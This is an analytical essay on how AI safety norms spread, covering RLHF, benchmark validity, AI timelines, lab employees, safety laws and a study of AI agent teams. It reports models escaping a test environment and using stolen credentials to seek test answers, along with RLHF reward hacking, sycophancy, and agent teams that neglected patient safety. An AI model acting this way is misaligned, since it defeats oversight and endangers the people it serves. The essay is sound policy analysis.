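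Some researchers use the term "AI safety" only for catastrophic risks from future systems. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would leave out many proposals for regulation and philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, in part, that the same causes often produce both small and large harms. For example, a language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because its training data contained such material. Researchers who study only one of these harms may miss a solution from work on the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that if safety meant only future catastrophes, companies could talk about it constantly while resisting rules on the harm they cause today. They want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

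Catastrophic risks might get less attention in such a broad field. Supporters of a broad field reply that people should compare projects by how much harm each would prevent, and that work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most. This is sound in principle, but people can't measure how much a project reduces the chance of a disaster in ten years. A company that wants to report progress will therefore tend to work on problems it can measure now, such as a chatbot's rude answers.

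Ren and colleagues prefer a narrower definition, limited to research goals that experiments can separate from general improvements in capability. Suppose a project tries to reduce the hospital chatbot's dosing errors by giving it more medical knowledge. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count this as safety research because of its aim. Ren and colleagues probably wouldn't, because the same work makes the model more capable. The broad definition seems better for deciding whose expertise is relevant, and the narrow one for deciding what a donor who cares about safety should fund. But a customer can't use either definition to judge whether a product is safe, because a project can meet both and still fail.

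### How a safety technique became standard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best example of a technique that safety researchers developed and the whole industry adopted. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. RLHF then adjusts it in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.
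2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. Typically, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is about 73%.
3. The language model practises on many more requests, and the computer adjusts it to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

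Paul Christiano wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that it was meant as a first step. Many plans for controlling advanced AI depend on people judging what a system does, and Christiano wanted to get the simplest version working so that researchers could study where it fails.

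Companies had a more immediate reason to use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, so their feedback is a practical way to teach a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive replies. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months, and RLHF soon became a normal part of training leading models, including GPT-4 and Claude.

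RLHF spread much faster than secure coding, as Rogers's theory of diffusion would predict, since users could see the benefit as soon as they typed a question. It also reached the last stage of uptake, because the finished systems behaved differently. But companies could adopt the technique without adopting the concerns behind it. An engineer can use RLHF to improve customer ratings and never ask whether a more capable model could fool the people doing the rating. Christiano warned about this dilution when he cautioned against treating any progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

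### Did human feedback make AI safer overall?

Christiano thinks the early research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was worthwhile. He argues that other safety proposals use the same components, and that it is hard to persuade anyone to work on the subtle failures of a method that nobody has built. Critics reply that RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems.

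The two sides argued over the size of this effect in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. One critic guessed that ChatGPT alone had led to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly thanks to RLHF. Christiano answered that if total investment was $200–500 billion, an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5% and might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks. The critic thought the damage was greater, because much of the new money would go directly into building more general AI.

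They also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed. Christiano argued that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use. OpenAI had released one model trained mainly by imitation and a later one trained with RLHF, which Christiano described as a real but modest improvement. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. If Bing was trained without RLHF, those replies would suggest that the technique was commercially essential, but the claim about its training was an outsider's guess.

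Another critic argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters. That is right, but doing it sooner brings forward the harm as well as the benefit. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, they had an extra year to study its failures while companies had the same year to profit from it. The net effect depends on who used the time better, which nobody has measured.

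Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made chatbots less abusive and more likely to refuse dangerous requests. But it rewards answers that people approve of, which aren't always true or safe. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for cheerful text and ended up turning every topic into a wedding party, because weddings scored highest.

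Telling users what they want to hear is a more realistic version of this problem. In the 2024 study, more capable chat models did this more. Ren and colleagues found a similar trend in models trained only to predict text, so RLHF can't be the whole explanation.

### Making safety claims easier to check

Ren and colleagues want anyone who introduces a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so the maker of a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and compare the results without much work. But a correlation that was accurate when a benchmark came out may mislead people a few years later. When TruthfulQA was new, larger models did worse on it because they had picked up more popular misconceptions. By 2024, more capable models did better.

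Another option is to compare the same model with and without a new safety technique. Researchers who study how models detect unfamiliar inputs usually do this, but others have let similar norms lapse. Early work on whether image models can cope with blurred or damaged pictures used measures that corrected for general ability, but later work moved away from them. BBQ includes some questions with clear answers only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind reported results on the clear ones as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer measures with the correction built into the formula, because it would apply by default and nobody would have to remember the norm.

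Outside evaluators have less reason than a company to choose a flattering test. They can also keep some questions private so that developers can't train on them, as *The MASK Benchmark* did with 500 of its 1,500 examples. But an outsider who ran R-Judge exactly as instructed would still have ranked a program that always outputs "unsafe" above five real models, so evaluators also need the freedom to criticise the test.

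More precise claims about benchmark results would help too. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks people already understood, 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, and only 34% explicitly documented their blind spots. They want researchers to call a result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", which suggests that the result predicts what will happen in ordinary use.

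Their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, show how far the two can differ. It refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% about sexual content. In a sample of real conversations, about 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 5.93% were sexual. If the model refused real requests at the same rates, then for every 100,000 requests of all kinds it would answer about one self-harm request (0.022 × 0.0005) and 900 sexual ones (0.152 × 0.0593). The refusal rates alone would hide most of this difference. Even the adjusted figures don't measure how much harm the answers do, and one answer about self-harm could be worse than hundreds of sexual ones.

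Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, for papers that claim to reduce existential risk. In the discussion of Scholl's essay, one reader feared that researchers with nothing to say about safety would learn to fill it in convincingly, much as authors responded to ethics flags by rewording their papers. A defender of the sheet replied that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to attack. This helps only if someone reads the answers and can withhold funding or publication when the answers are poor.

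## Can norms spread before transformative AI arrives?

A safety norm has to reach practitioners before they build the systems that need it. Supporters of norm diffusion therefore have to compare how long each route takes with how much time is left. They can estimate how long a route takes by adding up its steps. The time left is harder to estimate, because forecasts of transformative AI differ by more than a decade and forecasters often predict different events.

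### How long each route takes

| Route | Steps | Measured | Judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New submission rule | Chairs agree on a rule, authors follow it at the next deadline | Conferences meet once a year; NeurIPS scheduled under five months between deadline and decisions in 2026 | Time to persuade the chairs | About a year |
| Short course for working engineers | Wait for a course, take it, use it at work | Courses last weeks or months | How soon engineers use what they learn | 3–12 months |
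| Degree course | Take it, graduate, gain influence | Length of a degree | Years needed to gain influence | 5–15 years |
| Textbook | Write it, persuade lecturers to adopt it, then wait as for a degree course | Length of a degree | Everything else | 8–25 years |

A submission rule can change what authors write within a year, but changing their methods can take longer. Adaptive attacks took about three years to become a normal test of defences, even within one subfield.

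People may wait longer for a short course to start than they spend taking it. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide to training programmes and fellowships, notes that they run once or twice a year and accept applications only briefly. These programmes mostly serve people who want to enter the field, though, and a company could start training its own engineers without waiting for one to open.

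The slowest step for a degree course is waiting for its students to gain influence, and there seem to be no good measurements of how long that takes. Hendrycks and Woodside's example of students who became professors allowed 13 years. It may be quicker now, because ICLR has needed so many new area chairs that a successful PhD student might shape what reviewers expect within a few years of graduating.

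The estimate for textbooks allows two to four years for writing and one to six years for adoption, on top of the delay for a degree course. It could easily be too optimistic, since secure coding has taken decades to spread, partly because textbooks left it out.

### How quickly AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress with time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model is expected to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling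 rate, horizons would grow about tenfold a year and reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about 22 months.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that large would move the 22-month estimate by only about four months. However, a tenfold increase in the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

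Models are also weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the newest models' work on such tasks as borderline acceptable, up from clearly below standard a year earlier.

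METR also studied how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't properly check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

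### What forecasters expect, and when

These measurements don't give a date for transformative AI, so forecasters have to add their own judgement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

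Two weeks later Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagreed mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that one would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

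Two other forecasts give even shorter timelines. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate for a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
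|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI fully automates AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, without a slowdown | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence, without a slowdown | Median perhaps early 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

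The ten-year gap between Patel and Erdil therefore partly reflects that they are answering different questions. AI could match every expert years before companies had reorganised around it or built enough robots to automate physical work. Automating AI research also might not lead to an intelligence explosion, since a lack of computing power could slow progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow.

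The deadline for spreading a norm is when practitioners' habits stop affecting the most dangerous systems. That could be when AI takes over AI research, well before full automation. Someone who agrees with Erdil about 2040 may therefore still have less than 14 years to spread a norm.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose a programme achieves nothing until its delay ends, then delivers its full value if transformative AI hasn't arrived. Suppose too that the chance of arrival is the same every year. If the median wait is *m* years, there is a one-half chance that AI hasn't arrived after *m* years, a quarter after 2*m*, and so on. A programme with a delay of *d* years therefore keeps this share of its value on average:

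share kept = 0.5^(d/m)

Patel's 2030 is about four years away and Erdil's 2040 about 14. Treating both as medians, which Patel's isn't quite, gives these results:

| Delay | Median of 4 years | Median of 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 84% | 95% |
| 5 years | 42% | 78% |
| 15 years | 7% | 48% |

The chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year is about 16% with the four-year median and 5% with the 14-year median. With a median of 15 months, close to Jurkovic's, the one-year programme would keep 57% of its value, the five-year programme 6% and the 15-year programme almost nothing.

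The table also shows that, with a 14-year median, a 15-year programme would have to do twice as much good on completion as a one-year programme to be equally worthwhile. With a four-year median, it would have to do about 11 times as much. A textbook might manage that, since it could easily reach 11 times as many people as a short course. But those readers would also have to change how they work, and there is little evidence that teaching has this effect on engineers.

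The one-year figure may overstate the value of submission rules. Suppose the median time to transformative AI is four years. If a rule takes three years to change what researchers do, it keeps 59% of its value, and the 15-year programme would have to do only eight times as much good to match it.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Slow programmes can have early benefits, since students do internships and a lecturer who prepares a safety course may start testing models differently in their own research. Suppose a fifth of a 15-year programme's benefit arrives after one year, another fifth after five, and the rest at the end. The programme would keep 30% of its value with the four-year median, four times the figure in the table, and 63% with the 14-year median. These figures assume that the early benefits are real, and a programme has gained very little if its first-year students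 merely leave the lecture more interested in safety.

The yearly chance may also change over time, judging by Erdil's two estimates. If an intelligence explosion would also count as the deadline, a 20% chance of one before 2029 means about 11% a year until then. The chance must then fall to about 4% a year to keep the median at 2040. Using these rates lowers the value kept by a five-year programme from 78% to 71%, but leaves the 15-year programme at 48%.

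A steeper fall would help slow work more. Suppose the chance of transformative AI arriving is 20% a year for five years, then drops to 3% because current methods have stopped improving. The median is only about three years, yet a 15-year programme keeps 24% of its value. If the chance instead starts at 5% and rises by five points every year, the median is between four and five years, and the same programme keeps almost nothing. To judge slow work, field-builders need to consider both the median and how the yearly chance would probably change if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then.

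A financial crash could lower the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely frontier labs were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. A crash would probably make rapid AI self-improvement less imminent, though it might also reduce the donations that pay for courses.

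Governments could also agree to a pause. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts plans for a worldwide pause, which supporters hope would last decades, with plans for a race that nobody manages to stop. In a race, the safest companies might have only as long as their lead over competitors to prepare, perhaps two or six months, which is too short for a degree course to help. If governments began a 20-year pause two years from now, a 15-year programme would finish during it. With the four-year median, there is a 71% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived before the pause begins. Even a 10% chance of such a pause would raise the programme's expected share from 7% to 14%.

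People working on safety may also achieve more if AI arrives soon, because fewer others will have had time to help. With the four-year median, a one-year programme is twice as valuable as an otherwise equal five-year one, but this rises to three times if work is worth twice as much when AI arrives within five years. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note, suggests an opposing effect. It estimates that a future in which people keep control of AI would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than by 2027, partly because institutions would be better prepared. Someone would therefore need to reduce the risk of an AI takeover 1.3 to 1.5 times as much on the 2027 timeline to do equal good.

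Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers may well meet that condition, but that donors probably have more influence on somewhat longer timelines, because new projects take time to put money to use. It considers outreach to students much less valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045.

### The case for moving to faster work

Jurkovic makes the strongest version of this case, arguing that if AI greatly accelerates AI research in 2027 and alignment remains unsolved, preventing a catastrophe may require a pause or a sharp slowdown within six to 12 months. Jurkovic thinks most people doing nontechnical safety work have plans that are unlikely to produce results that quickly, and that they should instead press the labs to slow down, lobby California's government, or prepare to lobby the federal government after a much worse AI incident.

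This advice would end most university outreach but still includes some norm change. Jurkovic wants people at the labs to become more willing to devote computing power to safety and to make other sacrifices for it. A campaigner could start immediately with the people who already train the models.

The large field-building organisation 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It also suggested that others consider work that would produce results sooner. One of its reasons was a chance to influence AGI "before laws and norms are set in place". This is a reason to work on norms now, provided that the work can affect them in time.

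Field-builders could also, in theory, postpone slow work. They could spend three years on urgent projects, then start writing textbooks if transformative AI still hadn't arrived. In the simple model with a 14-year median, this delay would reduce the expected value of a 15-year programme by about 14%, which seems acceptable if the urgent projects are good.

Forethought objects that people can't always postpone slow work without losing much. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and over nine years that rate would make a group between 2.4 and 7.5 times as large. Nobody can make up those nine years of recruitment and mentoring at the end. This is a good reason to keep existing teachers and courses going, because they would grow over that time, but a weaker reason to start a new textbook, which can't train anyone until it is finished.

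### Does long-term work keep its value?

Forecasters change their minds often enough that planning around one date is risky. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

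80,000 Hours has moved its dates later. Until January 2026, it used the phrase "AGI by 2030" in its announcement. It then changed this to "within the next decade" because it now considered 2030–2035 more likely than the period before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. Later that year, Patel moved towards earlier dates. Field-builders who had redesigned their programmes after each revision would have finished very little.

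Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive strengthens the case for slow work, but only modestly. Someone who gives equal weight to two forecasts, with medians of four and 14 years, has an overall median of about seven years. A 15-year programme keeps 27% of its value under this mixed forecast, compared with 23% under a seven-year median with a constant yearly chance of arrival. Nearly all of that 27% comes from the possibility that the longer forecast is right.

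Another argument for planning for later dates appears in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, an earlier online discussion. One participant put the chance of short timelines at 25–70% but was still wary of moving everyone from movement-building into research, suggesting that most of humanity's chance of survival might lie in longer timelines. This argument is persuasive only if nothing people do now would help much on short timelines. If a slowdown or better testing could prevent a disaster in 2028, extra help would be especially valuable on short timelines.

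Trained people could also be ready when an accident makes others willing to listen, as Harvard's ethics teachers were when ChatGPT raised interest in their subject. AI incidents can attract attention quickly. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action after AI agents attacked a company in July. But those who could respond in July had trained years earlier or learned the subject fast. Another incident next year would similarly favour people already at work and short courses that could expand within weeks. Jurkovic advises waiting for a far worse incident before lobbying federally, which also suggests that July's incident created only a limited opportunity.

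The remaining hope is that AI will be adopted slowly enough for norms to spread first. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmarks with records of AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If projected and recorded task lengths both kept doubling at METR's pace, real work would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the lag may be longer, but it would have to be much longer to give a 15-year programme enough time.

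Companies outside the AI industry may take longer still to rely on advanced AI, and engineers who learned better habits could prevent many ordinary accidents in the meantime. But slow adoption wouldn't necessarily delay the most dangerous systems. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, AI research becomes fully automated while most governments and industries have barely adopted AI. In that scenario, a textbook might still make hospital software safer in 2035, but it would have come too late to influence the engineers who trained the first AI systems able to replace them.

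## Whose norms matter when a few companies and their AI agents build the leading systems?

The engineers who train the leading systems work for very few employers. In its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI counted 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies working alone produced 87 and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, so the count is incomplete, but no reasonable selection would put universities back in the lead. A norm that spread through every university would affect these models only through the students the companies hired.

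### Who writes the code, and who builds on the models

AI agents now write most of the code at several of these companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share written by its model Claude at more than 80% in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put his company's share at roughly 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). At Google, the AI-generated share of new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 75%, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

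People at Anthropic still choose the goals and review the results. But the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and nobody can read eight times as much code with the same care. The company therefore has Claude check each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. When an agent writes the code, an engineer's habit of coding carefully matters less, while the engineer's habits in setting goals and reviewing work matter more, as do the agent's instructions.

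Far more people build on these models than train them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about 80% of them outside the group OpenAI calls knowledge workers, according to its *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Stanford HAI counted 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, though only about 207,000 had at least ten stars, a rough sign of interest from others. Its quarterly figures for Hugging Face add up to about 1.2 million models uploaded that year, more than three times the 2023 total. Many of these are experiments that nobody uses, but the people deciding how to use AI must still number at least in the hundreds of thousands.

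Some developers also release open weights, letting anyone download a trained model's parameters and run or alter the model. In 2025 this was the second most common way to release a notable model, after access through the developer's own servers.

### Risks in training and risks in deployment

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed environment during an internal cybersecurity test. The models used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems and look for the answers to the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. No customer had deployed it, so more careful deployment by customers could not have prevented the attack. The people who could have prevented it were those who trained the model, built the test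 environment or decided that the test was safe to run.

But Hugging Face's staff detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Good security habits at an ordinary technology company limited the damage from a frontier lab's mistake. This is an argument for spreading norms widely, although a more capable model might not have been caught.

Other risks arise only when somebody deploys a model. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent change prescriptions without asking a pharmacist. The company that trained the model doesn't know which drugs the hospital uses or who is on duty at night. The hospital's engineers do, and they decide what the agent may change. For harms like this, ordinary practitioners are still the right people to persuade.

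Open weights mix the two kinds of risk. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who downloads it can retrain it to comply. The developer's most important decision is therefore whether to release the weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

### What the employees' letter shows

A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but they didn't ask any company to slow down.

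The letter is good evidence that concern has spread beyond safety specialists. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories from the first evening. The signatories include several chief scientists, people who work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), a recruiter and an account executive.

The list of signatories is weaker evidence about how many employees agree. Anthropic supplied 533 of the first 1,134 names, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Google's signatories are a tiny share of its well over 100,000 employees, although most of those employees don't work on AI. The signatories also disagreed among themselves, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. About 24% signed anonymously, which suggests that some of them expected trouble at work, though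 others may have just wanted to avoid publicity.

The letter also can't show how much power employees have, because their employers largely agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI endorsed the idea in a company statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatories wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which suggests a limit on what norms can do. On this account, a researcher at a frontier lab could believe in slowing down, have colleagues who all agree, and still help to train the next model on schedule. Further persuasion inside that company wouldn't change much. The researcher needs a reason to believe that rival companies would slow down as well, which is why the signatories asked for tools to verify it.

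By contrast, the breach itself changed OpenAI's behavior almost at once. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Can employees stop a release?

In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be more at odds with their managers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

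These sources can't show how common such doubts are, since worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. It is also unclear whether the doubts have changed any decision. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. Either change could have come from staff pressure, the July breach, or executives' own worries.

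Some employees favour keeping the strongest models inside the company. That would prevent misuse by customers, but it would not prevent an accident like the one in July, which involved an internal model. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point to Mills. Keeping the models internal would also leave fewer outsiders able to examine them, so safety would depend even more on the norms of the company's employees.

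Earlier disputes are a better test of employees' power because the employees wanted something their employers didn't. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Employees this united and this hard to replace can overrule a board, but there is no known case of them using that power to delay a model.

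In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a new letter about military AI in 2026. A norm that depends on staff pressure can lapse when the staff change or when jobs become harder to find.

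### How company safety policies became law

One norm inside frontier labs became law fairly quickly. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required it to strengthen its protections before going further if tests showed that a model had reached a certain level of dangerous ability. OpenAI published a similar policy that December. Such policies are now called frontier safety frameworks.

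The idea already had wide support among specialists. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for frontier labs, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that labs should test for dangerous capabilities and 93% that labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Some missed the deadline and faced no penalty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from January 2027. The norm went from one company's policy to a legal duty in about two years and four months, much faster than secure coding spread, but it had to spread only to a few companies, whose policy staff all knew one another's work.

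Supporters of norms can argue that the voluntary policies made the law possible. Once several companies had published frameworks, they could not easily tell legislators that the requirement was unworkable. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Neither was standard practice in the industry. Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced SB 1047, then succeeded with a bill that mostly required what leading companies already said they did. This is only one case, though, and the governor gave other reasons for the veto.

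The opposing argument is that a voluntary policy binds a company only while the company wants it to. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under a voluntary policy, the company also decides whether it has kept its promises. OpenAI pledged in its framework to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it had better controls. Several outside experts thought the July breach might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote about it.

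Other voluntary practices have weakened. Stanford HAI found that developers became less open about their models in 2025, after becoming more open the year before. According to a commentary from Fudan University, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40. Changes in the questions and in the companies rated may explain some of that fall.

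Law seems necessary to stop companies from abandoning a norm, but SB 53 leaves them much freedom. Each developer writes its own framework, decides how much risk is too much, and can revise the document if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The main duties cover only companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue. New York's hiring law also let employers make the crucial judgements, and it achieved little. California can at least enforce what a company promises in its framework, and a company that weakens its framework has to do so in public.

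The strictness of the law still depends largely on norms inside the companies. California can hold a company to a demanding framework if its engineers and managers write one, but a vague framework gives the state little to enforce. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits might expose vague frameworks, but an auditor can't make a company adopt a stricter one.

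The legislators behind these laws don't think the laws are enough. In September 2026, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues asked the frontier labs, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, to agree among themselves on how fast to proceed, with independent checks that each was complying. They had already turned one voluntary norm into law, but this time they asked for a voluntary agreement because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

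### Why teams of AI agents checked less

Since agents write so much of the code, their habits may matter as much as the engineers'. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

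The agents received two targets: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety target meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients and would miss at least half of the sepsis cases, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Teams usually chose less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

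More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company that tests one agent alone can't reliably predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of organising the team. The table gives their estimates for the sepsis task across all five models. The last column shows how much of the improvement disappears after allowing for whether agents tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

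| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points, which could be chance | 74% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both a document and a lead | 32 points | 62% |

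Coders in the ordinary team tended to finish their own part and leave the rest to others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility when people do it. The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for making the finished program safe and allowed to change any file. The safety document seems to have made each agent more cautious within its own part, but it didn't make agents test more.

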